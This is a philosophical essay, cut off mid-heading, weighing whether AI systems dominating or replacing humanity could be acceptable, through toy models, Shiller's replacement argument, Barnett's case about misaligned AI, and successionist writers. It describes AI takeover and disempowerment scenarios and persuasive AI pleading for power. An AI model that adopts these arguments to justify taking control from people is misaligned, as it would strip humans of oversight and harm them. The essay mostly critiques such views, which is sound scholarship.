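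This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that weakness makes a creature useless. It is less reassuring about how the strong would treat a useful one. Grace notes that people can't take ants' labour by force, but the lack of communication explains that too. Planters could threaten the people they enslaved because they could talk to them, and an AI system that could tell humans what it wanted could threaten them in the same way.

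### How much overlap is enough

An invented valley shows how these things combine. Its land feeds 100 families when they farm it themselves. Then a ruler who doesn't eat takes over part of it. The ruler wants the families to have food, which is an aim they share, and also wants to put up statues, which is an aim they don't share. The number of families the valley can feed then depends on four things:

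- *p*, the ruler's power, is the share of the land it controls.
- *s*, the overlap, is the share of that land on which it grows food for the families.
- *g* is how many times as much food it grows per acre as they do.
- *c* is the share of the statue land that the families can no longer farm.

**families fed = 100 × [(1 − p) + p × s × g + p × (1 − s) × (1 − c)]**

The three terms are the food from the land the families kept, the food the ruler grows for them, and whatever they can still grow around the statues. In the table, the ruler is assumed to farm twice as well as the families do (g = 2).

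| Overlap (s) | Power (p) | Statues ruin the land (c = 1) | Statues leave it usable (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 140 | 145 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 172 | 181 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 100 | 145 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 60 | 105 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 28 | 109 |

The families are better off under a more powerful ruler when their aims and the ruler's overlap a lot. If the overlap is small and the statues ruin the land, more power is a disaster for them, but the same ruler does them no harm if the statues leave the land usable. How the weaker party fares therefore depends on what the ruler's other aims use up, as well as on how much the two sides agree.

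Skill can make up for limited overlap. If the statues ruin the land, the families gain from the ruler's power whenever *s* × *g* is more than 1. A ruler who farmed ten times as well as they do could use nearly nine-tenths of its land for statues and still leave them slightly better off. If there is no overlap, no amount of skill helps, and a ruler with nine-tenths of the land would leave enough for only ten families.

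Human dominance has affected different creatures differently in this way. People with power over nature have wanted many of the same things as other people and have become far better at producing them. They have little in common with orangutans, and they clear the forest where orangutans live to plant oil palms. They have even less in common with the worms around deep-sea vents, but so far they have wanted almost nothing from there.

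The valley example doesn't account for how much the ruler wants. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that agents differ in how much they gain from extra power. A ruler who wants ten statues will stop at ten, but one who wants as many as possible will eventually want the fields too, and the more skilful it is, the more uses it will find for them. So the skill that could make a ruler generous may also make it more likely to use up what others live on.

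### A ruler that doesn't need people

An AI system doesn't need food or breathable air. It needs chips, electricity and land, so its needs might overlap with ours mainly in that we would compete for the same resources, as settlers in Tasmania competed for land with the people already there. If such a system came to dominate the world, people couldn't count on shared interests to protect them. They would have to rely on its needing them or wanting what they want.

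*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans have benefited more than they realise from being needed. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because neither can run without human work. People in a rich city can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas have their own reasons to supply it, and because customers earn money by doing work that others want. Even the worst regimes in history have needed people, and have eventually collapsed when they failed to meet people's basic needs.

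If AI systems did the work better and more cheaply, this protection would weaken. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to care what its citizens thought. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, until many people can't afford necessities even though the economy is growing. People who owned shares might live well for a while, but like Hume's weak creatures, they would keep their property only as long as those with more power allowed it.

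No AI system has to seize power for any of this to happen, so it isn't an AI takeover in the usual sense. A takeover by systems that no longer needed human work would remove the same protection faster. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted technological progress, which is unlikely because society can get in the way of technology. This is a reason to doubt the forecast, though AI progress has shown little sign of stopping so far, but it doesn't suggest that people would be safe if machines did replace them.

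### Whether the weak could say what they want

If people could build a system that shared their aims, it might not matter whether the system needed them. But they would have to tell it what those aims were, or at least show it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks whether a much weaker party could do this. He supposes that ants have got humans to serve them and to carry out their wishes as the ants themselves understand them, which is how people usually hope to direct AI. He describes how this goes in seven short fictional memoirs by the ants' human servants.

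In the first scenario, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, and take great satisfaction in it. Then a disease kills many of the ants. The humans keep building bridges because they have never studied disease, which no ant could have thought to ask them to do. In the second scenario, the humans have more freedom and use it to breed anteaters on vast farms, because killing anteaters is what satisfies them. The ants would be appalled if they could understand what an anteater farm is, but they can't.

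The next three memoirs restrict the humans to rule out such schemes. In the first, they may study the world but must act only as before. In the second, they may only pass on information, and in the third, they may do only things that an ant could recognise. Each time, a fungus destroys the colonies even though the humans know what it is. In the third memoir, they lead infected ants away from the nest but may not make an antifungal drug.

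In the sixth memoir, the anthill is sacred, but the humans may change anything else. They fill the galaxy with laboratories devoted to protecting ants, who remain on Earth and don't know what a planet is. In the seventh, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. It decides that some would like to travel at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has a right answer, since an ant that understood physics would hardly be an ant.

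Problems like this can arise even between humans. In 1840, British officials and Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. Its English text gave the Crown sovereignty over New Zealand, but its Māori text used a word closer to "governorship" and promised the chiefs that they would keep their authority. The two sides have argued ever since about what the chiefs agreed to.

Still, some of the memoirs are worse than others. The ants in the sixth one miss out on a great deal, but they are safe in their anthills, and Conitzer allows that some readers might find this acceptable. Asking a ruler to leave you enough to live on is easier than describing everything that would be good for you. Even that request can fail if the ruler can do a kind of damage you have never thought of, as ants couldn't ask for protection from a fungus.

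Conitzer also accepts that the comparison may exaggerate the gap. AI systems might be only somewhat cleverer than the best human experts, so people with enough time and help could still follow what was going on. He finds it hard to be confident of this because humans evolved so recently. If there are moral facts, a far cleverer system might discover the right thing to do without our instructions. But people might not like what it found. Conitzer imagines that the right thing could be to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a particular kind of lizard.

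### Whether humans share aims with one another

The case for human rulers assumes that humans want similar things. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks how far this is true. The essay starts from an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI takeover, that a future not shaped by human values would contain almost nothing worthwhile. Yudkowsky thinks even a small departure from those values could be enough to cause this. For example, a system with every human value except a dislike of boredom might spend eternity repeating one perfect experience.

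Small differences could matter this much because values that agree about ordinary life can disagree completely about extreme cases. The blogger Scott Alexander compares moral systems to the train lines around San Francisco. All the lines follow the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so a passenger can take any train, but further on they go to different cities. A utilitarian and a religious believer both think people should give to charity. With unlimited power, the utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer might have everyone sing hymns forever.

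Carlsmith argues that this applies to humans as much as to machines. Some utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while others care only about preventing suffering. The two groups have similar bodies and habits of thought, and they read the same blogs, but at the extreme the first wants a universe full of bliss and the second would prefer an empty one. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content for everybody to have perfect experiences inside a machine, which Yudkowsky thinks would be a catastrophe. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, like Francis and Charles. Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the convenient hypothesis that everyone would agree after enough reflection.

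He thinks a great many humans would do much better than a machine that cared only about making paperclips, so he doesn't conclude that people should fear each other as they would fear such a machine. But he suspects that people are as safe as they are partly because nobody has ever had the power to impose their values on everyone. Courts, elections and rival armies have kept *p* small. This is also why it is frightening that a few people might use AI to rule everyone else, even though the rulers would be human.

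Carlsmith's argument seems right about aims, but a shared species also guarantees shared interests. Stalin's values were terrible, but he needed air, farmland and people to obey him. A human tyrant who reflected for a thousand years and came to want something very strange would still need a habitable place while pursuing it, whereas an AI system might not.

One reader of the essay objected that the fear of beings with different values would also apply to new people. Every new person has slightly different values and slightly reduces everyone else's influence, yet hardly anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion. The reader thinks the same might be true of a world with many more AI systems than humans, provided they weren't warlike or united against us. Different values don't by themselves make newcomers dangerous, but new people arrive as babies,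 grow up in somebody's care, and mostly have to earn a living by doing something useful for others. AI systems needn't do any of this. And as Carlsmith points out, having many competing AI systems instead of one wouldn't help if all of them were indifferent to human welfare.

### What AI systems learn from human writing

AI systems may still have much more in common with people than ants do. Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, so the models learn how people talk about grief, promises and cruelty, and then train them further to behave in ways that people approve of. If a woman asks such a system to help keep her grandmother safe, it is unlikely to suggest locking the grandmother in a vault, and it can explain why that would be a bad idea. This removes much of Conitzer's difficulty, at least as long as AI systems think mostly in concepts that people share.

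Training on human writing does less to show that AI systems share our aims than that they understand them, since a con man can understand his victim's hopes very well without sharing them. Human writing includes the account books of slaveholders as well as the pamphlets of their opponents, and a system could learn from either. Developers intend further training to bring out the better values, but it mostly tests how a system behaves in fairly ordinary situations, where many different sets of values would lead to the same behaviour. Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith quotes, observes that false beliefs get corrected because they lead to failed predictions, but that strange goals don't get corrected in the same way. Carlsmith again replies that human values have no such check either.

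A system trained on human writing would quite possibly share people's aims about as well as people share one another's. Humans have survived much disagreement about aims because even their worst rulers depended on the same harvests as everyone else. A dominant AI system would not depend on those harvests, so people would be equally safe under it only if its aims were closer to theirs than most human rulers' aims have been.

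## Impartial grounds: welfare, moral agency and achievement

People can also defend human dominance on grounds other than species membership. They can argue that humans have especially rich lives, can work out what is right and act on it, or create knowledge and art. A fair-minded visitor from another planet could accept any of these as a reason, but not loyalty to our own species. However, if the visitor had a richer life, better judgement or finer art than we do, the same reasons would give it a better claim to rule than ours.

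### Rich lives

A pig can enjoy food, company and a warm place to sleep. A woman can enjoy all of these, and can also read novels, laugh at an old family joke and look forward to her daughter's wedding. Many people conclude that a human life can contain far more good than a pig's. If they are right, we have a reason to save the woman first from a fire, but not yet a reason for her to rule the pig. Similarly, getting more out of music than your neighbours doesn't entitle you to run their lives.

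Rich human lives would justify dominance only if they depended on it and their value outweighed the harm it does to everyone else. They do depend on it up to a point, since people who spent their days avoiding predators would have had little time for literature. It is much less clear that their value outweighs the harm, because the suffering of farmed animals may already cancel out human happiness unless fish and chickens count for very little.

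If richer lives entitle us to take land from creatures with simpler ones, then beings whose lives were as far above ours as ours are above a pig's would be entitled to take it from us.

### Moral agency

Humans are moral agents, meaning that they can recognise moral reasons and act on them. A lion can't wonder whether it ought to leave a zebra alone, and as far as anyone knows, no animal except humans could give up a practice because it was cruel.

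This ability would justify dominance only if humans used it and needed power over other species to do so. So far, humans have used that power mostly for their own benefit.

Moral agency also supports only a limited kind of rule. A guardian may manage a child's inheritance because she can judge what is good for him and he can't yet, but she has no right to spend it on herself. Similarly, humans might be entitled to make decisions for animals if they did so for the animals' benefit. An AI system that judged more wisely than humans and was less easily tempted would be a better guardian for animals, and perhaps for humans too.

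### Knowledge and art

*Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) adopts the philosopher Guy Kahane's argument about the cosmic importance of humans and their achievements. Kahane holds that a thing is important to the extent that it affects the total value of the domain it belongs to. If there is no life elsewhere, all the value in the universe is on Earth. If humans and the things they do are also worth far more than other animals, then humans are the most important thing in the cosmos.

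Bernard Williams denied that humans have cosmic importance, because the universe has no point of view. Kahane's argument doesn't require the universe to have one, but it does require some things to be valuable in themselves and not only to somebody, which Korsgaard would deny. The argument also doesn't show that humans are a good thing, since something can be important because it is bad. Kahane points out that even pessimists can accept that life on Earth has value, because they think the value is negative.

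Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that human knowledge could be our gift to any aliens who arrived after we were gone. But that knowledge might be worth nothing if nobody came. *It's OK to be biased towards humans* compares knowledge without a reader to a book of wonderful theorems floating in an empty universe, which it calls a worthless lump of carbon. If that is right, achievements matter because of the lives they enrich, and this ground mostly repeats the one about rich lives. People who think a beautiful proof is valuable even if nobody reads it will disagree.

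Those who defend human dominance by its achievements would still have to show that the achievements needed dominance. Some did, because poets and mathematicians ate what farmers grew on cleared land. But Homer composed his poems without battery cages, and writers today could also work without them.

Achievement stops being a reason to favour humans if machines can achieve more. Lavazza and Vilaça mention Ai-Da, a robot that draws what is in front of its camera and also produces original artworks. If robots came to paint better than people, anyone who valued paintings purely for their own sake would have no reason to want human painters.

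### Shiller's case for replacing humanity

The philosopher Derek Shiller accepts what follows from caring about rich lives, whoever has them. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humans should eventually make way for artificial creatures with better lives. The argument has four premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, creativity and the ability to love.
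2. It will be fairly easy to leave out the faults that spoil human lives, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
3. If people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Resources are limited, and the land, energy and materials that keep humans alive could support better artificial lives instead.

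Shiller concludes that once such creatures are possible, humanity should arrange its own extinction. Nobody would have to die early, because people would have fewer children in each generation, or none. The last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. Shiller doesn't want anyone to force this on people, and accepts that a right to have children may permit them to refuse. He claims only that it would be "the good and decent thing" for humans to do as a species. Successionists, who welcome or at least accept the replacement of humans by AI, often go further.

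Most of Shiller's philosophical argument is for the third premise. Shiller starts with a case in which people damage the climate for a small gain to themselves. Their choice will affect who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who later suffer from the damage would never have existed otherwise. If those people's lives are worth living, the choice didn't make any of them worse off. Most of us still think it was wrong. Shiller infers that it was wrong because it meant choosing a future with worse lives over one with better lives. If so, we also have a reason to choose the better lives when the people living them would be artificial.

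One could answer that people must not harm the future but needn't improve it. Shiller replies that distinguishing harm from a failure to improve requires a default future for comparison, and there may be none when everything depends on what we choose. He adds that most large policies both help and harm later generations. If only the harm counted, people could hardly ever justify a policy that was good on the whole.

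These are strong arguments for giving some weight to the welfare of future beings, whoever they are, but weaker arguments that we would lose little by being replaced. Shiller treats the loss as small if the last humans are comfortable, but people want more than comfort. An artificial child could learn Welsh and inherit the farm, but couples who longed for a baby would still be giving up something that many parents count as the best part of their lives. Some people would happily adopt an artificial child instead, though many would not.

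The fourth premise holds only while resources are scarce. Suppose all the available resources would produce 1 unit of welfare if humans used them and 10 if artificial creatures did. If humans use half the resources and artificial creatures use the rest, replacing the humans raises total welfare from 5.5 to 10. If humans use only a thousandth, replacing them raises it from 9.991 to 10, a gain of less than 0.1 per cent. So if artificial creatures could use the resources of other planets, leaving the Earth to humans would barely reduce total welfare. Shiller says that keeping small communities of humans for the sake of diversity would be consistent with the spirit of the proposal.

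The second premise seems the least secure. Shiller answers several objections by imagining designers who can give their creations any character they like. If struggle and failure make human lives deeper, he argues, designers could include the right amount of both, whereas humans are unlikely to have ended up with exactly the best amount by luck. If the variety that humans add to the world is valuable, designers could create more variety than nature did. He also thinks it would be easier to start afresh than to cure people of their faults with medicine, because nobody designed human bodies for repair.

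Nobody can yet design minds in this way, because developers cannot fully control what AI systems learn from human writing. Shiller's argument therefore supports, at most, successors that people have designed carefully and understand well. It gives very little support to an AI system that seized power because its developers had failed to control what it wanted.

Shiller says that the first premise is an assumption, and that readers may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its premises. Those who doubt that machines can be conscious can reject the first, but he warns that this position is precarious because later discoveries about the mind might prove them wrong.

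### Successors as an insurance policy

Lavazza and Vilaça would support creating artificial successors only if humans were going to die out anyway, for instance because of climate change or an incurable virus. They think humans have absolute intrinsic value as conscious, rational beings. They argue that if we can't save ourselves, we should try to save some of that value.

Their plan borrows from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother hopes that a robot will learn to replace her dying daughter. Robots would study particular people and copy their voices, memories, tastes and affections. An algorithm would help choose which traits to pass on, so that the robots could inherit our better qualities and fewer of our vices. Since nobody could build billions of these robots, somebody would also have to decide which people to copy.

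Lavazza and Vilaça think these robots would probably not be conscious as humans are. They argue that the robots would still have some value, for two reasons. The robots could behave well even without moral motives, as Klara does when she gives up a part she needs, hoping to help the girl. They could also try to restart life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms, until conscious beings existed again. Lavazza and Vilaça conclude that the robots would have a new, intermediate kind of value, greater than that of a useful tool but less than that of a conscious being.

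In the commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, the philosopher Alexandre Erler accepts that an insurance policy could be sensible but doubts that this one would secure much value. He suspects that very few of us would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, unaware of anything we did, even if we became brilliant pianists or finished a great novel. He also doubts that there would be much value in a world full of systems like the game-playing program AlphaZero, each taking its own field to new heights with no conscious being to notice.

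Erler acknowledges that some philosophers think knowledge, friendship and getting what you want are good for you whether or not you feel anything. If they are right, unconscious robots might have these goods too. People might even survive as such robots, if a person is just a chain of connected memories and intentions and machines could have those without being conscious. Erler finds these assumptions unpersuasive, and thinks that even if they were true, the goods might be worth little without conscious experience.

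The sleepwalker example is convincing about the robots' own welfare, but it is a weaker objection to the idea that they might bring conscious life back. A seed bank has no experiences, but it could be very valuable after a disaster. However, Lavazza and Vilaça's robots would be worth having for this purpose only if they were likely to succeed, and nobody knows how to make conscious life from chemicals. Erler suggests reading the proposal as a case for trying to create conscious successors.

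Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that a superintelligent AI system that destroyed humanity might be a successor of sorts, since humans would have made and taught it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother but had both good and bad descendants. Erler thinks this unlikely. In the usual accounts of how AI might go wrong, people build a system as a tool, and it pursues its task in a way they never intended, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure quickly. We have no particular reason to expect a system built only to be useful to have the qualities we value in ourselves.

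### Whether a utilitarian should prefer aligned AI

Total utilitarians want the greatest sum of welfare, regardless of who has it. Matthew Barnett, who has worked on forecasting AI, argues that they therefore have no clear reason to prefer aligned AI, which shares human preferences, to misaligned AI. Unlike an asteroid that killed everyone, AI systems that did so would probably go on to build a civilisation, and its members might be just as happy as humans would have been.

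Barnett considers two reasons why a utilitarian might still prefer aligned AI. The first is that misaligned systems might be less likely to be conscious. He doubts this, because both kinds of system would learn from much the same data, and a conscious being can have strange goals. An AI system might get real satisfaction from making paperclips, just as a man who longs for a luxury watch does from buying one. He also thinks consciousness is probably not rare. Octopuses seem to have it, although their last common ancestor with humans was a very simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago.

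The second reason is that humans might want to fill the universe with happy beings, and aligned AI would help them. Barnett replies that few humans want this. People mostly spend money on themselves and their families, and when they create large numbers of conscious creatures, it is usually for food. Many would rather preserve wild habitats than use the land for beings with better lives. He thinks humans care so little about total welfare that misaligned AI systems might care more. He concludes that the value of aligning AI is unclear on this view and may be close to zero. He still supports alignment work, because aligned AI would be much better for the people alive now.

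His critics mainly reply that he focuses on the wrong source of value. When people work, shop and travel, any happiness they create is mostly a by-product. Someone who set out to create good lives, after thinking hard about what makes a life good, could produce vastly more welfare with the same resources. The critics conclude that what matters most is how much future rulers will deliberately devote to creating such lives.

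A simple formula shows why the reply matters. Let *R* be the resources available, *a* the share the rulers use to create good lives deliberately, *d* the welfare per unit of resources used this way, and *b* the welfare per unit that the remaining resources produce as a by-product.

**total welfare = R × [a × d + (1 − a) × b]**

Suppose *R* is 100, *b* is 1 and *d* is 1,000. The numbers are invented.

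| Share used deliberately (a) | Total welfare |
|---|---|
| none | 100 |
| 0.1% | about 200 |
| 1% | 1,099 |
| 10% | 10,090 |

A world in which a tenth of people care about creating good lives, and control a tenth of the resources, is then about a hundred times better than one in which nobody does. Trade might make it better still. One critic suggests that people who want status will bid for things like land on Earth or the prettiest stars, leaving computing power cheap for those who want to use it to create good lives.

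Barnett in effect answers that *b* may not be much smaller than *d*. An AI system might make itself blissfully happy for purely selfish reasons, and its happiness would count as much as if someone else had provided it out of kindness. If *b* were 500, the world in which nobody acted deliberately would score 50,000, and the world with a tenth of its resources devoted to good lives would score only slightly more, at 55,000. The critic replies that selfish beings have no reason to create more beings like themselves, so very few of them might exist to enjoy this happiness.

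They also disagree about who is more likely to aim at good lives. Another critic offers a toy model in which there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours, in equal shares. If AI carries out human wishes, your values get a thousandth of the influence. If a misaligned system instead holds a thousand sets drawn at random, yours has a one in a thousand chance of being among them, and would then get a thousandth of the influence. On average your values get a millionth, so you should much prefer humans to stay in charge.

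Barnett objects, much as the reader of Carlsmith's essay did, that the same worry would apply to each new generation of humans. Hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago. His critic answers that our grandchildren will share far more of our background than an AI system would. They will feel pleasure and pain and have some sympathy for others, which is probably a large part of why people become utilitarians.

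The critics have the stronger argument, though by less than the toy model suggests. Systems that learn from human writing don't get their values at random from a million possibilities, so the real gap is probably much smaller than a thousandfold. But a utilitarian who knows that some humans care about everyone's welfare, and knows very little about what a misaligned system would care about, has a reason to prefer the humans. Barnett does show that this reason doesn't depend on their being human. If we learned that a particular AI system cared more about everyone's welfare than we do, and would act on that concern more reliably, a total utilitarian would have to prefer the system.

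### Children or corporations

Many people who are relaxed about AI replacing us think of AI systems as humanity's children. Parents don't expect their children to share all their tastes, and are usually glad if they flourish in a way the parents would never have chosen. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks it is just as accurate to compare AI systems to the corporations we create. Optimists imagine our automated children spreading through the universe and making strange new kinds of art, but he says it is just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo doing the same in pursuit of some strange new kind of profit.

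Comparing AI systems to companies is a useful correction to comparing them to children. Children inherit human emotions and grow up in somebody's care, whereas a company, like an AI system, pursues whatever its makers and competitors have pushed it to pursue. The company comparison may be too gloomy in one respect, because an AI system might have feelings of its own and a company does not. However, companies depend on human workers, customers and shareholders, which makes them less alarming than an AI system with the same goals.

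Christiano thinks unaligned AI might not be worthless, and he gives an example. Suppose a computer could simulate the early Earth, with evolution taking a slightly different course and producing another intelligent species. We could watch many such species, look for one that would treat others well if it had the chance, and hand our world over to it. If every civilisation in our position did the same, the species in charge across the universe would have much the same mixture of values as otherwise, but on different planets. No civilisation would have had to risk building an AI system with worthless goals.

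Nobody could run this experiment now, and running it might be monstrous, because evolution on the simulated planet could involve as much suffering as it did here. The chosen species might also guess that somebody was watching and pretend to be kind. Christiano offers the case mainly to show that at least one sort of unaligned AI could be a good successor, so it makes sense to ask which others could. He would still much prefer to build aligned AI, since people who remain in control can always choose a successor later. Barnett replies that the people alive today will grow old and die during the wait, and that keeping humans in charge of the choice appeals only to those who already trust human values.

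Christiano also fears that people will answer the question badly. Developers can train AI systems to be charming and persuasive regardless of the systems' real aims, so systems with worthless aims might plead movingly for the right to own property and run their own affairs. Most people may find it hard to care about such a system without also thinking that it deserves power. In an interview with Christiano, podcast host Robert Wiblin pointed out that people do separate the two in the case of pigs, since they can think pigs should have good lives without wanting to give them a share of the economy to run.

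This distinction applies to all three impartial grounds. If AI systems can suffer, people should treat them decently, but it doesn't follow that AI systems should rule. Likewise, the fact that human lives matter isn't enough to show that humans should rule.

### Whether more intelligent agents would act better

Grilo (2023), in *Are we confident that superintelligent artificial intelligence disempowering humans would be bad?*, takes seriously the possibility that we needn't worry about what a very intelligent AI system would want, because it would work out what is right and do it. He guesses that the rise of humans "has been good to the universe" although it disempowered other animals, and suspects that the rise of AI could be good in the same way. He doesn't claim to know, and he doesn't want anyone to speed up AI as a result. His own later estimates of how much farmed animals suffer make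 the comparison with humans less encouraging than he intended.

Grilo's suggestion depends on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them. Without moral truths, there is nothing for a more intelligent agent to get right. But moral realism isn't enough by itself, as the mathematician Olle Häggström explains in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). A system that wants only to make paperclips might discover that killing everyone would be wrong and have no reason to care.

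Häggström answers that the system would have to care if the right versions of three theories were true: moral realism; cognitivism, on which moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false; and internalism, on which anyone who judges an act wrong has some motive not to do it. The system would then discover the moral truth, believe it and be moved by it, and would give up paperclips for something better. Häggström calls this combination a tall order, because philosophers dispute every part of it. He accepts that if the combination holds, most of his own case for expecting such a system to keep its original goal fails.

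Even meeting this demanding condition may not be enough, because a system could be moved a little by its moral judgements and still do wrong. Many people sincerely believe that they should give more to charity and feel some pull to do it, but spend the money on themselves. A system might also know everything about morality without making moral judgements of its own, just as an anthropologist can learn what a religion forbids without feeling any urge to obey.

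Human history gives the hope little support. More than half of the officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to plan the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates. Knowledge sometimes improves people's behaviour, as when they learn that fish feel pain and stop eating them, but this works best on people who already care about pain. One of Grilo's readers suggests that our ancestors first helped their relatives, then neighbours who might return the favour, then anyone who might hear about it and think well of them, until some people came to want to help everybody. An AI system could develop without going through these stages.

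Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is similarly doubtful in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He points out that neither philosophers nor the public agree about which moral code is best, so we can't predict what a system would do even if it found the right one and followed it. A utilitarian system would try to make humans happy, but if Shiller is right, it might try to replace us with something happier. A system that followed Kant would treat every rational being as an end and never merely as a means. It wouldn't lie to us or kill us, but it might not do much to help us flourish.

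Hendrycks asks whether a moral AI system would be good for humans. Someone who cares about everyone equally could accept that it might not be, but another of Grilo's readers thinks nobody should accept this too readily. On this reader's view, a system that took power from humans unnecessarily would be evil by most people's standards. If the true morality approved, it would have to be so different from ours that we may wonder why we should care about it. This argument is a little too hasty, since slaveholders could have said the same about the morality that condemned them. But slaveholders could have come to understand the case against slavery by listening to enslaved people. If nobody could explain to us why our removal was right, we couldn't tell whether the system was wise or merely powerful.

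### If AI systems feel nothing

Barnett's and Shiller's arguments both depend on AI systems being conscious. In the formula for total welfare, *b* includes whatever the AI systems feel. If they feel nothing, and nobody else is left, *b* is zero. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats the value of the future as a product of several factors, which helps to explain why we could so easily fail to reach a very good future. If consciousness is one of those factors, a civilisation without it would be worth nothing, however rich, peaceful and brilliant it was, because the whole product would be zero.

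A ruler that felt nothing could still do good if it wanted to create conscious beings with happy lives. For this reason, Christiano thinks a system's preferences matter much more than its experiences. But a misaligned system might not want to create such beings, and people who had let it take over because they thought it was happy would have made a terrible mistake.

If AI systems are conscious, the outcome could also have negative value. Pain probably evolved because it is an efficient way to steer an animal's behaviour. It might also be an efficient way for a ruling system to control billions of workers it needed, and a system with no sympathy for them would have no reason to look for a kinder method. If *b* is −10 and no one deliberately creates good lives, the total in the example falls from 100 to −1,000.

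It will be hard to tell which of these we are facing. Lavazza and Vilaça describe a test devised by Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner, which involves asking a machine whether it thinks of itself as something more than its body, and how it understands ideas such as reincarnation or swapping bodies. They think that advanced language models could easily pass, unless their training stopped them. But these models were trained on what humans say about such things, so passing wouldn't show that they experience anything.

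A utilitarian might respond to this doubt by calculating expected value. If an AI civilisation would contain ten times as much welfare as a human one if its members were conscious, and none if they weren't, it has the higher expected value whenever the chance that they are conscious is above 10 per cent. Barnett uses similar reasoning to argue that some doubt about AI consciousness doesn't settle the matter in favour of humans. But the result depends on the ratio of ten to one, when nobody knows the true ratio, and on ignoring the chance of widespread suffering. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the AI systems are conscious and happy, a 10 per cent chance that they are conscious and suffer just as intensely, and a 70 per cent chance that they feel nothing. If the welfare of the human civilisation counts as 1, the expected value of the AI civilisation is 0.2 × 10 − 0.1 × 10, which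 is also 1.

The two options also differ in what people could do about a mistake. If humans keep control and later learn that AI systems are conscious and happy, they can create more of these systems. If humans give up control and the systems feel nothing, there may be nobody left who could notice the mistake.

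## Whether the human precedent supports rule by AI

Nobody has ever lived under a dominant AI system, so people who try to imagine one often compare it with the rise of humans. Some of them find the comparison encouraging. Written out in full, their argument from precedent goes like this:

1. The rise of humans was good, although it cost other apes and many other animals their place in the world.
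2. A very capable AI system would stand to humans roughly as humans stand to apes.
3. So the rise of AI would be good too, although it would cost humans their place.

Hardly anyone states the argument this bluntly, though Grilo's guess about superintelligent AI comes close. Other writers state one of the steps and leave readers to infer the rest. This is one argument for successionism, the view that AI may or should replace us. Shiller instead argues from the quality of artificial lives, which doesn't require the comparison with apes.

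### Who argues this way

The roboticist Hans Moravec popularised the idea that intelligent machines will be our descendants. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected them to work for us for a while and then seek their own fortunes, as grown children do, while humanity faded away like an ageing parent. Jan Kulveit quotes him in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) as saying he was less alarmed than many because he saw the machines as "ourselves in more potent form".

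In *Robot* (1999), Moravec described how North American mammals wiped out most of South America's marsupials after a land bridge joined the continents. He thought robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market, though he hoped laws could make robot companies treat people well.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error. In *The future of AI* (2026), a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, he called AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and said people should embrace it with courage and pride. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Sutton thinks we can choose whether to regard these beings as our offspring and be proud of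 them, or as strangers and be horrified. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he also argued, at an event, that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella organises meetings about what he calls a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. Kulveit quotes him describing a kind of being "above man as man is above rodents", which is the second step of the argument, with rodents in place of apes. But Faggella requires the successor to be worthy, so he isn't committed to welcoming whatever AI system takes over.

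The movement attracted wider attention in 2026. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a "Worthy Successor" symposium at which Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Most audiences would have found this a platitude, but these guests had come to discuss an AI that would be much more than a tool.

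In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace us. Ginevra Lily Davis uses the same image in her essay "The Silicon Man", where she writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon". This repeats Aristotle's mistake of thinking that plants exist for the sake of animals, with humans in the place of the plants.

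Successionists seem to be few. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, says that handoverism is much more common among people who work on AI in San Francisco. On this view, humans survive but let a benevolent AI system decide where civilisation goes. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, recently denied that he or the company supports a handover, but Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's earlier writing suggests otherwise.

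### Good by whose standard

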